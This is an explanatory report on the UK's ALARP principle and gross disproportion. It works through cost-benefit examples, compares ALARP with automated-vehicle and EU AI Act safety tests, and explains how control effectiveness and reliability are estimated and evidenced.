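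HSE explains that valuing a prevented death at £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The figure is not the price of anyone's life. HSE doubles it for deaths from cancer because it believes people would pay more to avoid them.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also counts as benefits any injuries, illness and emergency response that the control would avoid. The duty holder may count installation, training and maintenance as costs, but must subtract savings such as avoided damage to the plant. The duty holder may not base the costs on a luxury version of the control if a standard one would do.

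### A £15,000 control

Suppose that a control costs £15,000, lasts 20 years and reduces one worker's yearly risk of death by 6 in 100,000. The sum has three steps:

- Deaths prevented: 0.00006 × 20 = 0.0012
- Benefit, at an illustrative £2 million per prevented death: 0.0012 × £2,000,000 = £2,400
- Ratio of cost to benefit: £15,000 ÷ £2,400 = 6.25

The owner may refuse the control if the disproportion factor is 3, but must install it if the factor is 10.

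The official value is out of date. HSE took it from the transport department, which used about £1 million for road schemes in 2001. HSE's checklist, last updated in July 2024, still lists £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, adjusts the 2001 figure for retail prices and gets about £2.5 million for 2025, which UKOPA treats as a minimum.

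| Value of a prevented death | Benefit of the control | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £1,336,800 (HSE, 2003 prices) | £1,604 | 9.4 |
| £2,000,000 (illustrative) | £2,400 | 6.25 |
| £2,500,000 (UKOPA, 2025 prices) | £3,000 | 5.0 |

All three values lead to the same decisions at factors of 3 and 10, but the first row compares a cost in today's money with a benefit in 2003 prices. This mistake makes a control look less worthwhile than it is. An owner who used the original £1 million would get a ratio of 12.5 and could wrongly refuse the control even at a factor of 10.

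The ratio also depends on when the costs are paid. HSE lets duty holders discount future amounts, giving them less weight than present ones. It recommends 3.5% a year for costs but an effective 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because people value safety more as they become richer. With the £2 million value, discounting reduces the benefit of the control from £2,400 to about £2,060. If the owner pays the full £15,000 at the start, the ratio rises to 7.3. If the owner instead pays £750 at the end of each year, the discounted cost is about £10,700 and the ratio falls to 5.2. HSE therefore expects an owner who rejects a control with large future costs to check whether discounting would change the answer.

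The uncertainty in the risk estimate has a bigger effect. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. It also warns that a ratio exceeding the disproportion factor by a smaller multiple than this is not a compelling reason to refuse a control, unless the owner has already used the extreme value. The ratio of 6.25 is only about twice the disproportion factor of 3. If the control actually reduces the risk by 18 in 100,000, the ratio is 2.1 and the owner has to install it. An inspector could therefore reasonably reject the owner's case even though the calculation appears to support it.

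Rare disasters are even harder to judge. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a life of 25 years, where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 and has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The benefit of eliminating the explosion is only £9,283, more than a quarter of which comes from preventing injuries. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000, which is very little for a disaster on that scale. The figure also depends on the estimated frequency. If explosions are ten times as likely as the analyst thought, it rises to £930,000. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE accepted that estimates of frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

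### Where the disproportion factors come from

The best-known disproportion factors come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point and that its inspectors of chemical and offshore sites used similar ones.

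The courts have never endorsed these or any other factors, and HSE knows of no authoritative guidance from them on what to take into account. HSE's main principle, which follows Lord Justice Tucker in *Edwards*, is that the factor should increase with the risk. HSE adds that a mistaken estimate leads to more unexpected deaths when the risk is high, so a larger factor gives some protection against error.

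The two circulars for inspectors gave more specific figures but did not quite agree. The one on chemical sites mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value and stated that it was not known how the factor should rise towards it. The other required a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. HSE has withdrawn both circulars, but its checklist is still in use and states in the explosion example that a factor of more than 10 is unlikely.

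A factor of ten is still used as a rule of thumb, even without the circular. UKOPA recommends it to pipeline operators who have not set their own value. This is stricter than Locke's advice for low risks. In the £15,000 case, the owner must pay under UKOPA's factor but has an argument for refusing under Locke's factor for workers. Since the law does not settle which is right, a duty holder should state the factor used, give reasons for it and show whether a different one would change the decision.

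Ability to pay does not count, so an owner cannot justify a lower disproportion factor by being short of money. ONR accepts that a shortage of resources can sometimes affect how soon the work can be done, and this may count as part of the "time" or "trouble" of the sacrifice.

### The dispute over nuclear spending

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety improvement is worth making only if it costs no more than its benefit. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* describes an apparent conflict between this rule and the test of gross disproportion, which can oblige a company to pay much more than the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company might spend £20 million to prevent one expected death, while the same money could prevent ten deaths through road schemes costing £2 million per death prevented. This comparison is weaker because the money a company saves by forgoing a safety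 improvement usually goes to its owners or customers rather than to the roads budget, and the people exposed to the extra risk may get nothing.

The complaint is loudest in the nuclear industry. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that many stakeholders believe the way operators and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. The Taskforce went further in its final report, calling Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and concluding that regulators frequently make decisions that are too conservative for the actual risk. It attributed this to a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. An inspector who allows an operator to leave out a control may be blamed for an accident but gets no credit for making the power station cheaper.

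The taskforce wants ministers, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that the taskforce also recommended that the government issue statutory directions to ONR and the Environment Agency on how to interpret ALARP. The taskforce does not intend to weaken nuclear safety, and expects safety to improve if people spend less effort on trivial risks.

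It is difficult to check how much money the ALARP test itself has wasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce does not directly cite its consultation responses or the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. It also lists other causes of high costs, including the near-monopoly in much of the industry, which gives companies little reason to challenge an expensive demand. An operator that can pass the cost on to its customers may fit an unnecessary control rather than argue about it.

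### What the government proposes to change

The UK government is keeping the tolerability framework but thinks the nuclear industry's interpretation of it has drifted towards excessive caution. It promised that an expert panel would define the framework's terms for nuclear use and report by June 2026. Separately, it plans to define gross disproportion in law.

The UK government's main example of excessive caution is the target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year for a member of the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government argues that the target leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit. But it is keeping the standard model of radiation risk, in which risk is proportional to dose, even at small doses. By the rule of thumb of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert,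 0.02 mSv carries a risk of 1 in a million, the same as HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risks.

So the target is no stricter than the framework the government wants to keep, and the formula would justify little spending to go below it. Even with HSE's doubled value for cancer and UKOPA's £2.5 million, removing the whole dose would be worth £5 a year for each person exposed. If 1,000 people received it, a factor of 2 would require the operator to spend at most £10,000 a year. An operator who spends millions to reduce such a dose does more than the test requires, perhaps because someone has treated the target as a rule.

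### The case for keeping the test

Many defenders of gross disproportion accept that some operators overspend, but attribute this to poor application. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles that officials drew up with the industry and its regulators, takes the same view. It notes that the legal duty does not mean minimising risk at any cost. It introduces no new requirements, which implies that operators and regulators could already be more proportionate under existing law. It advises them to match the effort to the risk and to agree when "enough evidence is enough", for instance when the harm would be hard to distinguish from the risks of everyday life.

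The principles also identify accumulated cautious assumptions as a likely source of waste. If an analyst doubles three inputs to be on the safe side, the estimated benefit of a control is eight times too high. An operator who then applies a factor of 10 may pay up to £80 for every £1 of real benefit. HSE partly justifies a higher factor as compensation for imprecise estimates, but also calls for conservative inputs in its checklist, so a duty holder who follows both may allow for the same uncertainty twice. Using best estimates and allowing for uncertainty only in the factor would remove much of the excess without changing the law.

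ORR, the rail regulator, found in 2025 that companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently, and recommended better understanding and training. A year later, it reported that the industry's standards body had launched a course and updated its cost-benefit tool. This shows that an industry can respond without a new legal definition, but not yet that its decisions have improved.

Reformers object that the ALARP test leaves out the harm from burning more gas while a reactor is delayed. Applying the test better would not fix this, because it weighs only the risks and costs of the duty holder's own business. ONR believes it has no power to consider the need to cut carbon emissions or to "keep the lights on", even in its wider decisions. The UK government intends to let ONR take account of climate, economic growth and national security. That could change decisions about reactors more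 than a new disproportion factor would, but it would also make it harder for people living near a site to see how much of their protection ONR had traded for benefits elsewhere.

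## How ALARP differs from other tests of acceptable risk

Tests of acceptable risk differ enough that a product can pass one and fail another. Under ALARP, the duty holder lists the further controls it could adopt and must justify each one it rejects. Car makers and many regulators abroad instead compare the remaining risk with a benchmark, such as a human driver or an older machine. EU laws on medical devices and AI also focus on controls, but leave less room to reject one because of its cost.

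### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car makers generally define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition from ISO 26262, the international standard on vehicle malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, applies the same definition to cars that work as designed but are still dangerous, for example when fog obscures a camera's view. As Koopman and Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 26262 treats a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical limit and does not specify whose judgement counts.

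In practice, engineers work through a vehicle's hazards one at a time and regard the vehicle as safe once none of them poses an unreasonable risk. They can then stop, but under ALARP they would have to keep adding controls until no further one was reasonably practicable.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends the absence of unreasonable risk as the top claim in an automated vehicle's safety case. It cites Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which has published a method for showing this. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives developers even more freedom by letting whoever writes the safety case define "safe".

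According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, American regulators decide whether a risk is unreasonable by considering the product's usefulness, people's exposure, the likelihood and severity of harm, the state of the art, the alternative designs available and the feasibility of eliminating the risk. The last three factors bring the test close to ALARP. The main difference is timing. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually orders a recall only after complaints or crashes, whereas a British duty holder must make the ALARP argument before operation begins.

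The United Nations and the EU use "unreasonable risk" for a different test. Under their rules for approving automated vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, point out that neither set of rules defines "risk" or "safety".

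### Positive risk balance

An automated vehicle has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry concluded that regulators should license automated driving only if it can be expected to meet this test, and the German car industry adopted the principle. Unlike this test, ALARP requires the developer to look for further controls, and it does not require a comparison with human drivers.

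Robotaxis are hard to compare fairly with human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A robotaxi that drives in fine weather on easy streets will therefore beat a national average without driving especially well. Its advantage may also come from newer equipment. If automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes and the driving software causes a few, the car can still look safer than an older fleet, even though a human driver in the same car would do better.

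Deaths are also too rare to measure early on. Koopman and Widen cite figures showing that people drive about 74 million miles per death in the United States and 192 million in the United Kingdom. A Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is good evidence about injuries, but the distance was too short to establish the rate of deaths.

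A fall in total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that a developer must explicitly justify such a transfer even if the overall risk falls. Like a test based on total risk, ALARP does not forbid the transfer, so a duty holder needs to record who gains and who loses from each control.

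### At least as safe as the existing system

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. A lower risk in one part of the system can offset a higher risk in another.

Under GAMAB, an operator whose new train is as safe as the old one doesn't have to improve it further, even if a cheap improvement is available. Under ALARP, the operator would have to make that improvement. GAMAB also needs a comparable existing system, which the developer of a new kind of machine may not have. For self-driving cars, human drivers can serve as the comparison, but regulators then have to decide whether matching their safety is enough. Nolte and colleagues found both answers in one German regulation. One clause accepts the ordinary risk of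 local traffic, while another requires evidence that the vehicles are safer than human-driven ones.

### "As far as possible" in EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer may therefore leave out a guard on a surgical robot if it would block the surgeon's view, but not just because the guard is expensive. The manufacturer must also show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, warned that ALARP includes an economic element that the EU directives of the time did not allow. HSE also tells its staff that some regulations derived from European law set a standard other than "reasonably practicable".

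The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because a reduction can be technically feasible and still cost far more than it is worth. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, which may allow providers to take cost into account. Article 9(5) also requires the remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, to be judged "acceptable".

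No court can settle how these clauses fit together until the duties apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain usually uses ALARP, but it has chosen a benchmark for driverless cars. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it travels to an "acceptably safe standard". Ministers must define this standard in a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads in Great Britain overall. The Act also uses the phrase "reasonably practicable", but to qualify the minister's duties in setting requirements for companies rather than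 to test whether a car is safe enough.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposed a minimum safety standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent human drivers. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The department rejected a stricter standard because nobody had defined one that could be measured, and because extra requirements could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Instead, it drafted ten principles for how the vehicles should behave, such as anticipating hazards, responding to emergency services and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

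A company must meet the standard whatever the cost. Once it does, the draft principles do not require it to look for cheap improvements. However, a British robotaxi operator also has duties to the public as an employer under section 3 of the 1974 Act, so it could need an ALARP argument as well.

None of this yet governs cars on the road. The part of the Act that contains the standard was not in force in June 2026, and ministers cannot authorise a vehicle under it until Parliament approves the safety principles. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026 but was still unused in September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). London's first robotaxis, which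 Wayve supplies to Uber, have private hire licences and so legally need a human driver.

### The Australian case for separating SFAIRP from ALARP

Some Australian engineers, the best known being Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis of the consultancy R2A, regard ALARP as a benchmark test and contrast it with SFAIRP, the wording of the legal duty. Cranenburgh, who summarised their argument for Engineers Australia, describes ALARP as reducing a risk until it falls below a target the organisation has chosen. Under SFAIRP, the duty holder instead identifies every practicable precaution, beginning with eliminating the hazard, and adopts all those that are reasonable, whatever the calculated level of risk.

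On their podcast, *Risk Engineers Talk Governance*, Robinson and Francis warn engineers who still rely on target levels of risk for safety decisions. Suppose a factory's target is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 and a new machine guard achieves it. An engineer who works to the target stops there, but one who follows Robinson and Francis also considers a £50 switch that cuts the power when someone opens the guard, and fits it.

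HSE replies that the two terms "mean essentially the same thing". Its version of ALARP would also require the £50 switch, even if the calculated risk were very low, just as it required the cheap checks on tenants' gas heaters. Australian law is also closer to British law than the dispute suggests. Slides from Engineers Australia (2013) list whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk" among the factors that determine what is reasonably practicable.

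HSE is right about British law, and Robinson and Francis are criticising a misuse of ALARP. But the misuse is common enough to justify their warning. Koopman and Widen also describe ALARP as reducing risks until they are tolerable or acceptable, and an operator could easily think its duty ends once it meets ONR's lower targets for nuclear sites. But the Australian approach also has a gap. In Cranenburgh's summary, it sets no upper limit on risk, so a duty holder who has taken every reasonable precaution has apparently done enough, however dangerous the activity still is.

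### Two hard cases

Suppose that a driverless car kills one person per 250 million miles, which makes it about 23% safer than the British average of one per 192 million. It lacks a thermal camera that costs £200 and would detect pedestrians in the dark. Each car will drive 250,000 miles in its lifetime, so it can expect to cause 0.001 deaths, and the camera would prevent 15% of them. At £2 million per prevented death, the benefit is

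0.001 × 0.15 × £2,000,000 = £300 per car

This is more than the camera costs, even without counting injuries, so the company has to fit it. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to fit the camera at any price up to £3,000.

Now suppose a prototype kills one person per 20 million miles, almost ten times the average British rate, even though its developer has adopted every reasonably practicable control. The table applies each test to both vehicles. The two EU rows are hypothetical, because the medical law does not cover cars and Article 9 does not apply directly to them.

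| Test | Car without the camera | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Fails | Passes if the risk is below the intolerable limit |
| Absence of unreasonable risk (ISO 26262) | Depends on judgement | Probably fails |
| Absence of unreasonable risk (UN and EU vehicle rules) | Passes only if it matches a careful driver | Fails |
| Positive risk balance | Passes | Fails |
| At least as safe as human driving | Passes | Fails |
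| As far as possible (medical devices) | Fails | Passes only if the benefits outweigh the risk |
| As far as technically feasible (AI Act) | Fails | Passes only if the remaining risk is judged acceptable |
| Careful and competent driver | Passes only if it matches one | Fails |

The first car passes the positive risk balance test because the test measures only total harm. Koopman and Widen predict that some of the public will object to a pattern of deaths that the company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. In the United States, the regulator would count the camera's low price against the company when judging whether the risk was unreasonable, but probably only after several pedestrians had been hit at night.

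Under the British driving standard, the result depends on how the car behaves. Beating the average does not prove that the car matches a careful driver. A careful driver slows down when it is too dark to see the road ahead, and a car that does the same might pass without the camera. A car that keeps its speed would probably fail, and its developer could correct that by changing the software or fitting the camera.

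Cases like the prototype are less common than they may appear. A safety driver, a lower speed limit and a closed test track are all controls, and a developer who has rejected them must show that each would be grossly disproportionate. The developer may also argue that testing on public roads now will save more lives later. Menon and Alexander accept that a safety case can include this argument, but only with explicit justification, because the developer may be unable to show that the risk is ALARP in the short term. The people at risk during the tests may also not be those who benefit later.

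### Too rigorous and too lax

In an appendix to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen argue that ALARP can be too rigorous for new or immature technology because a developer has to keep reducing a risk that is already reasonable if doing so is practicable. They argue that it can also be too lax, since a new technology may have no practicable control that would bring its risk down to a level people accept.

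The first half of the criticism is weak. A developer should have to fit a control like the thermal camera even after reaching an acceptable level of risk, and the gross disproportion test already exempts controls whose cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. An immature technology does impose a burden, because new options appear often and developers have to consider each one. But HSE asks duty holders to review the options only "from time to time", and does not expect them to adopt every improvement.

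The second half is stronger. The obvious answer is the intolerable limit, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, which applies even to a developer who has run out of controls. Suppose that 100 of the prototypes each drive 20,000 miles a year in a city of 500,000 people:

- Distance driven: 100 × 20,000 = 2 million miles a year
- Expected deaths: 2 million ÷ 20 million = 0.1 a year
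- Average risk to a resident: 0.1 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 5 million a year

The prototype is almost ten times as dangerous as a human driver, yet the average resident's risk is in the broadly acceptable region. Even a resident with a hundred times the average exposure would face a risk of only 1 in 50,000. The average risk would not reach the limit until the developer had 50,000 prototypes in the city.

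This happens because HSE's limit applies to one person's risk over a year, while a comparison with human drivers measures risk per mile. In principle, the limit addresses Koopman and Widen's concern, but it gives little protection while a fleet is small, when the technology is also least mature. A duty holder can fix this by adding a limit on risk per mile, based on careful human drivers.

Koopman and Widen recommend using several tests together. They would require a positive risk balance, no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, hardly any negligent driving and compliance with industry standards. They would also have developers apply ALARP or the absence of unreasonable risk to each behaviour of the vehicle. A developer who did all this would have to fit the thermal camera and could not put the prototype into service.

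## What makes a control effective and how that is shown

The calculation assumed the thermal camera would prevent 15% of a car's expected deaths. If it prevented only 0.5%, its benefit would fall from £300 to £10, and the company could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. An ALARP argument therefore depends heavily on control effectiveness, the share of a given risk that a control removes in the conditions in which it must work. Engineers have good methods for estimating this share for valves and alarms, but the methods work less well for controls that have learned their behaviour from data.

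### The parts of effectiveness

Take a system that detects leaking gas and shuts a valve. It removes the risk from a particular leak only if all of the following are true:

- The system covers the situation: gas from the leak reaches a detector that can sense it.
- The system works when called on: the detector gives a signal and the valve closes.
- The system acts in time: the valve closes before the gas reaches a source of ignition.
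- The system lasts: years of wear have not spoiled it, and it survives the heat or blast of the accident.

In *Safety barriers*, a review mainly for the Norwegian oil industry, Sklet (2006) separates similar parts of effectiveness and illustrates why they differ. A shutdown valve that closes every time is perfectly reliable, but it may leak internally and let some fuel through. The number, type and position of gas detectors determine how many leaks they can sense, while their reliability is the chance of a signal once gas has reached them. Sklet also asks what triggers the control, since nobody can judge an alarm without knowing what sets it off. The Energy Institute, a professional body, has comparable criteria and adds interactions between controls.

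The parts multiply. Suppose that the detectors cover 80% of leaks, the system works in 95% of those cases, the valve closes in time in 90% of the cases that remain, and the equipment then survives long enough in 90% of the rest:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.62

The supplier can truthfully advertise 95% reliability, yet the system leaves 38% of the risk in place, almost eight times the 5% a buyer might expect. An analyst must not count a failure twice in this calculation. If the supplier's test already counted a late closure as a failure, for example, the analyst should leave out the separate 90% for timeliness. The calculation also assumes that all leaks are equally harmful. If the 20% that the detectors can't sense are the largest leaks, they may account for most of the risk.

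### Presence, compliance and feasibility

A control can be in place without having any effect. After the Buncefield overflow, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* specified that a site may count a control as a layer of protection only if it includes a means of detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and acting in time. A high-level alarm with its own sensor meets only the first requirement, because a person or an automatic system still has to respond and needs a working valve or pump switch to do so.

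A control may also be effective against one harm but not another. A bund, the wall that surrounds a fuel tank, can keep spilt petrol out of a river but does not stop a vapour cloud from forming above the spill. The same guidance gives fire-fighting systems no credit for saving lives in a vapour explosion, because they cannot prevent the ignition or shield people from the blast. An effectiveness figure therefore means little unless the duty holder states which harm it refers to.

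Compliance means that a control meets a written requirement. It matters because a standard often includes lessons that a single site would take decades to learn. Under the fuel storage guidance, a site may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for automatic protection that does not comply with the relevant standard, BS EN 61511. However, a gas detector that complies with every clause of its product standard is still ineffective if it is installed where the gas never reaches it.

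Feasibility concerns whether the duty holder can build the control and keep it working, how much money, time and trouble that would take, and what new risks it would create. A warning sign, for example, is highly feasible but usually not very effective. In an ALARP argument, effectiveness determines the benefit of a control and feasibility determines the sacrifice, so a team should estimate them separately. If the team lowers its estimate of a control's effectiveness because the control is expensive, it counts the expense twice and may reject a control the law requires.

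### Why elimination comes first

A duty holder should look for controls in order, from eliminating the hazard down to relying on instructions. This order is often called the hierarchy of controls, and it broadly runs from most to least effective because each step down adds things that have to go right for the control to work.

A hydraulic fluid that cannot burn prevents fluid fires, even from causes nobody foresaw, without relying on a sensor or a timely response. Storing less fuel leaves the hazard in place but limits the harm even if every other control fails. Further down the order, a firewall is passive, so it works without having to detect anything, but it covers only certain fires and somebody may cut a hole in it for a cable. An automatic shutdown is active and, according to Sklet, needs a sensor, a decision and an action. If each of these works 99% of the time, the shutdown works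 about 97% of the time.

An instruction relies on a person to notice, decide and act, often under stress. HSE's *Control systems*, a guidance page for inspectors, treats an operator who has to respond as part of the safety system and gives a typical chance of failure of about 1 in 10, even when the system is well designed. Lapses in training and supervision can also be harder to notice than a missing wall.

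The order is a sensible starting point, but each case still needs its own estimate. The bund is passive but gives no protection against a vapour explosion, whereas an operator who stops the pump in time prevents the accident. Involving people in the response can also increase the harm, because sending operators to investigate a suspected overflow may put more of them in the vapour when it ignites.

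### Layers of protection analysis

Most dangerous sites rely on several controls in sequence. Layers of protection analysis, which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s, estimates how often all of them fail:

accident frequency = frequency of the triggering event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a control does not work when it is needed. The formula gives the right answer only if the PFD includes every way the control can fail to prevent the accident. For the gas detection system above, the PFD would be 0.38, not the 0.05 its brochure implies.

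Suppose that an operator fills a petrol tank 100 times a year and forgets to stop the pump once in 1,000 fills. The triggering event then happens 0.1 times a year. An alarm prompts the operator to stop the pump, with a PFD of 0.1, and an automatic shut-off has a PFD of 0.01:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or 1 in 10,000 years

This estimate is too low, because the person who forgot to stop the pump also has to answer the alarm. If they have fallen asleep, they will probably miss both the time to stop the pump and the alarm. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns against counting the alarm as a separate layer in this situation. Without counting the alarm, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, ten times as high.

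The alarm does count when the trigger is a stuck level gauge, if the alarm has its own sensor and the operator is free to respond. If the gauge sticks once in ten years, the full formula applies and adds 0.0001 a year, for a total of 0.0011. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) contrasts studies that consider one trigger with those that consider several leading to the same accident. Leaving out a trigger makes every control look better than it is. A review of real studies for HSE found that analysts had not identified the triggers comprehensively, so they may have underestimated how often the controls would have to work.

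To estimate the expected deaths from an overflow, the analyst multiplies the likelihood of the overflow by the chance that the vapour ignites, the chance that somebody is nearby, and the number of people the ignition would kill. The result can be used in the cost-benefit formula for gross disproportion. Running the analysis with and without a proposed control shows how much risk reduction the control would provide for its cost.

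### Failures that controls share

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the controls fail independently. Suppose that two identical channels, such as two level switches that can each stop the pump, each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 100. Now suppose that a tenth of each switch's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a technician who sets both to the wrong height. Each switch then has a 0.09 chance of failing on its own and there is a 0.01 chance that both fail at once:

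(0.09)² + 0.01 = 0.0181

This is almost twice the independent figure. The error grows quickly as the channels improve.

| Each channel fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,920 |

In the last row, an analyst who assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of about 100. Adding channels doesn't help much. A third 1-in-10 switch would reduce the chance of total failure from 0.0181 to about 0.0107, but no number of identical switches can bring it below the 0.01 chance of a shared failure. Money spent on a separate power supply or a second technician would reduce the risk more.

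The fraction of a tenth is only an illustration. The real fraction is difficult to measure because joint failures are rare, so the fuel storage guidance favours treating two controls as one if they share a sensor, a valve or an operator. A site may argue for partial credit after a detailed study, but if the second control shares components with the ordinary control system, the site may claim no more than a tenfold reduction from it.

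Engineers can reduce shared failures by using different designs, for example a float switch beside a radar gauge. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) warn in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York, that such diversity is particularly hard to achieve between software components. They suggest giving each component a different specification, since two teams that work from the same flawed specification can make the same mistake.

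### Evidence for a figure

Records from the site itself, or one very like it, are the best source for a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because they reflect the effects of local dust, maintenance and staff. But a good control is seldom called on and seldom fails, so the records may contain few events. Operators of fuel sites have learned to be cautious about gas detectors, which historically have not been highly reliable because their performance depends on position and upkeep as well as on the instrument.

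When real demands on a control are missing, tests can supply them. For example, an engineer can trip a shutdown system every month without waiting for a real leak. However, manufacturers usually test in clean conditions, and the fuel storage guidance warns that performance on site may be considerably worse. When a test would be unsafe, engineers can use analysis instead. One method is the fault tree, in which the analyst works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. This is a good way to find weaknesses such as a shared power supply, but it does not reveal kinds of failure that the analyst never imagined.

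Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, most often for human error. It deserves the least weight because the consultants in the study Miller cited disagreed widely. Under the fuel storage guidance, a competent specialist should base the estimate on information from the operators who fill the tanks.

A figure for a control's effectiveness goes out of date, whatever its source. Sklet describes a European project that distinguished between the confidence justified by a control's design and the confidence justified in operation, which may be lower if an audit finds poor management. For each control, the duty holder should know how its performance could degrade, which checks would reveal this and how often to make them.

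### The rule of three

Engineers often want to know what a run of successful tests proves. Suppose that a control has a probability p of failing in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
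- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If a control is tested n times without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Supporting a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 4,700 trials.

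Industry sorts automatic protection into four safety integrity levels, each ten times as demanding as the one before. Sklet reproduces the band for each level, and the rule gives the number of trials without a failure needed to reach the least demanding end of each band.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
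| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Multiplying the failure rates of two controls to estimate how often both fail together is valid only if they fail independently, which testing them separately cannot show. Thirty trials of each without a failure suggest that each fails no more than 1 time in 10, and multiplying gives 1 in 100 for both. Testing the pair together would take about 300 trials to support the same figure, but would also catch shared failures.

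The same rule applies to time and distance. Ten years without a failure puts an upper bound of about 0.3 a year on the failure rate, so a clean record at a single site supports only a modest claim. A robotaxi company would need about 576 million miles without a death to show, on this evidence alone, that its cars were no worse than the British average of one death per 192 million miles.

### Why trials of a learned component are seldom representative

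The rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use. This is plausible for a shutdown valve, which does much the same thing each time. But a learned component, such as software that finds pedestrians in a camera image, may never receive the same input twice. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that nobody can currently show the reliability of AI components to the level expected of conventional technology.

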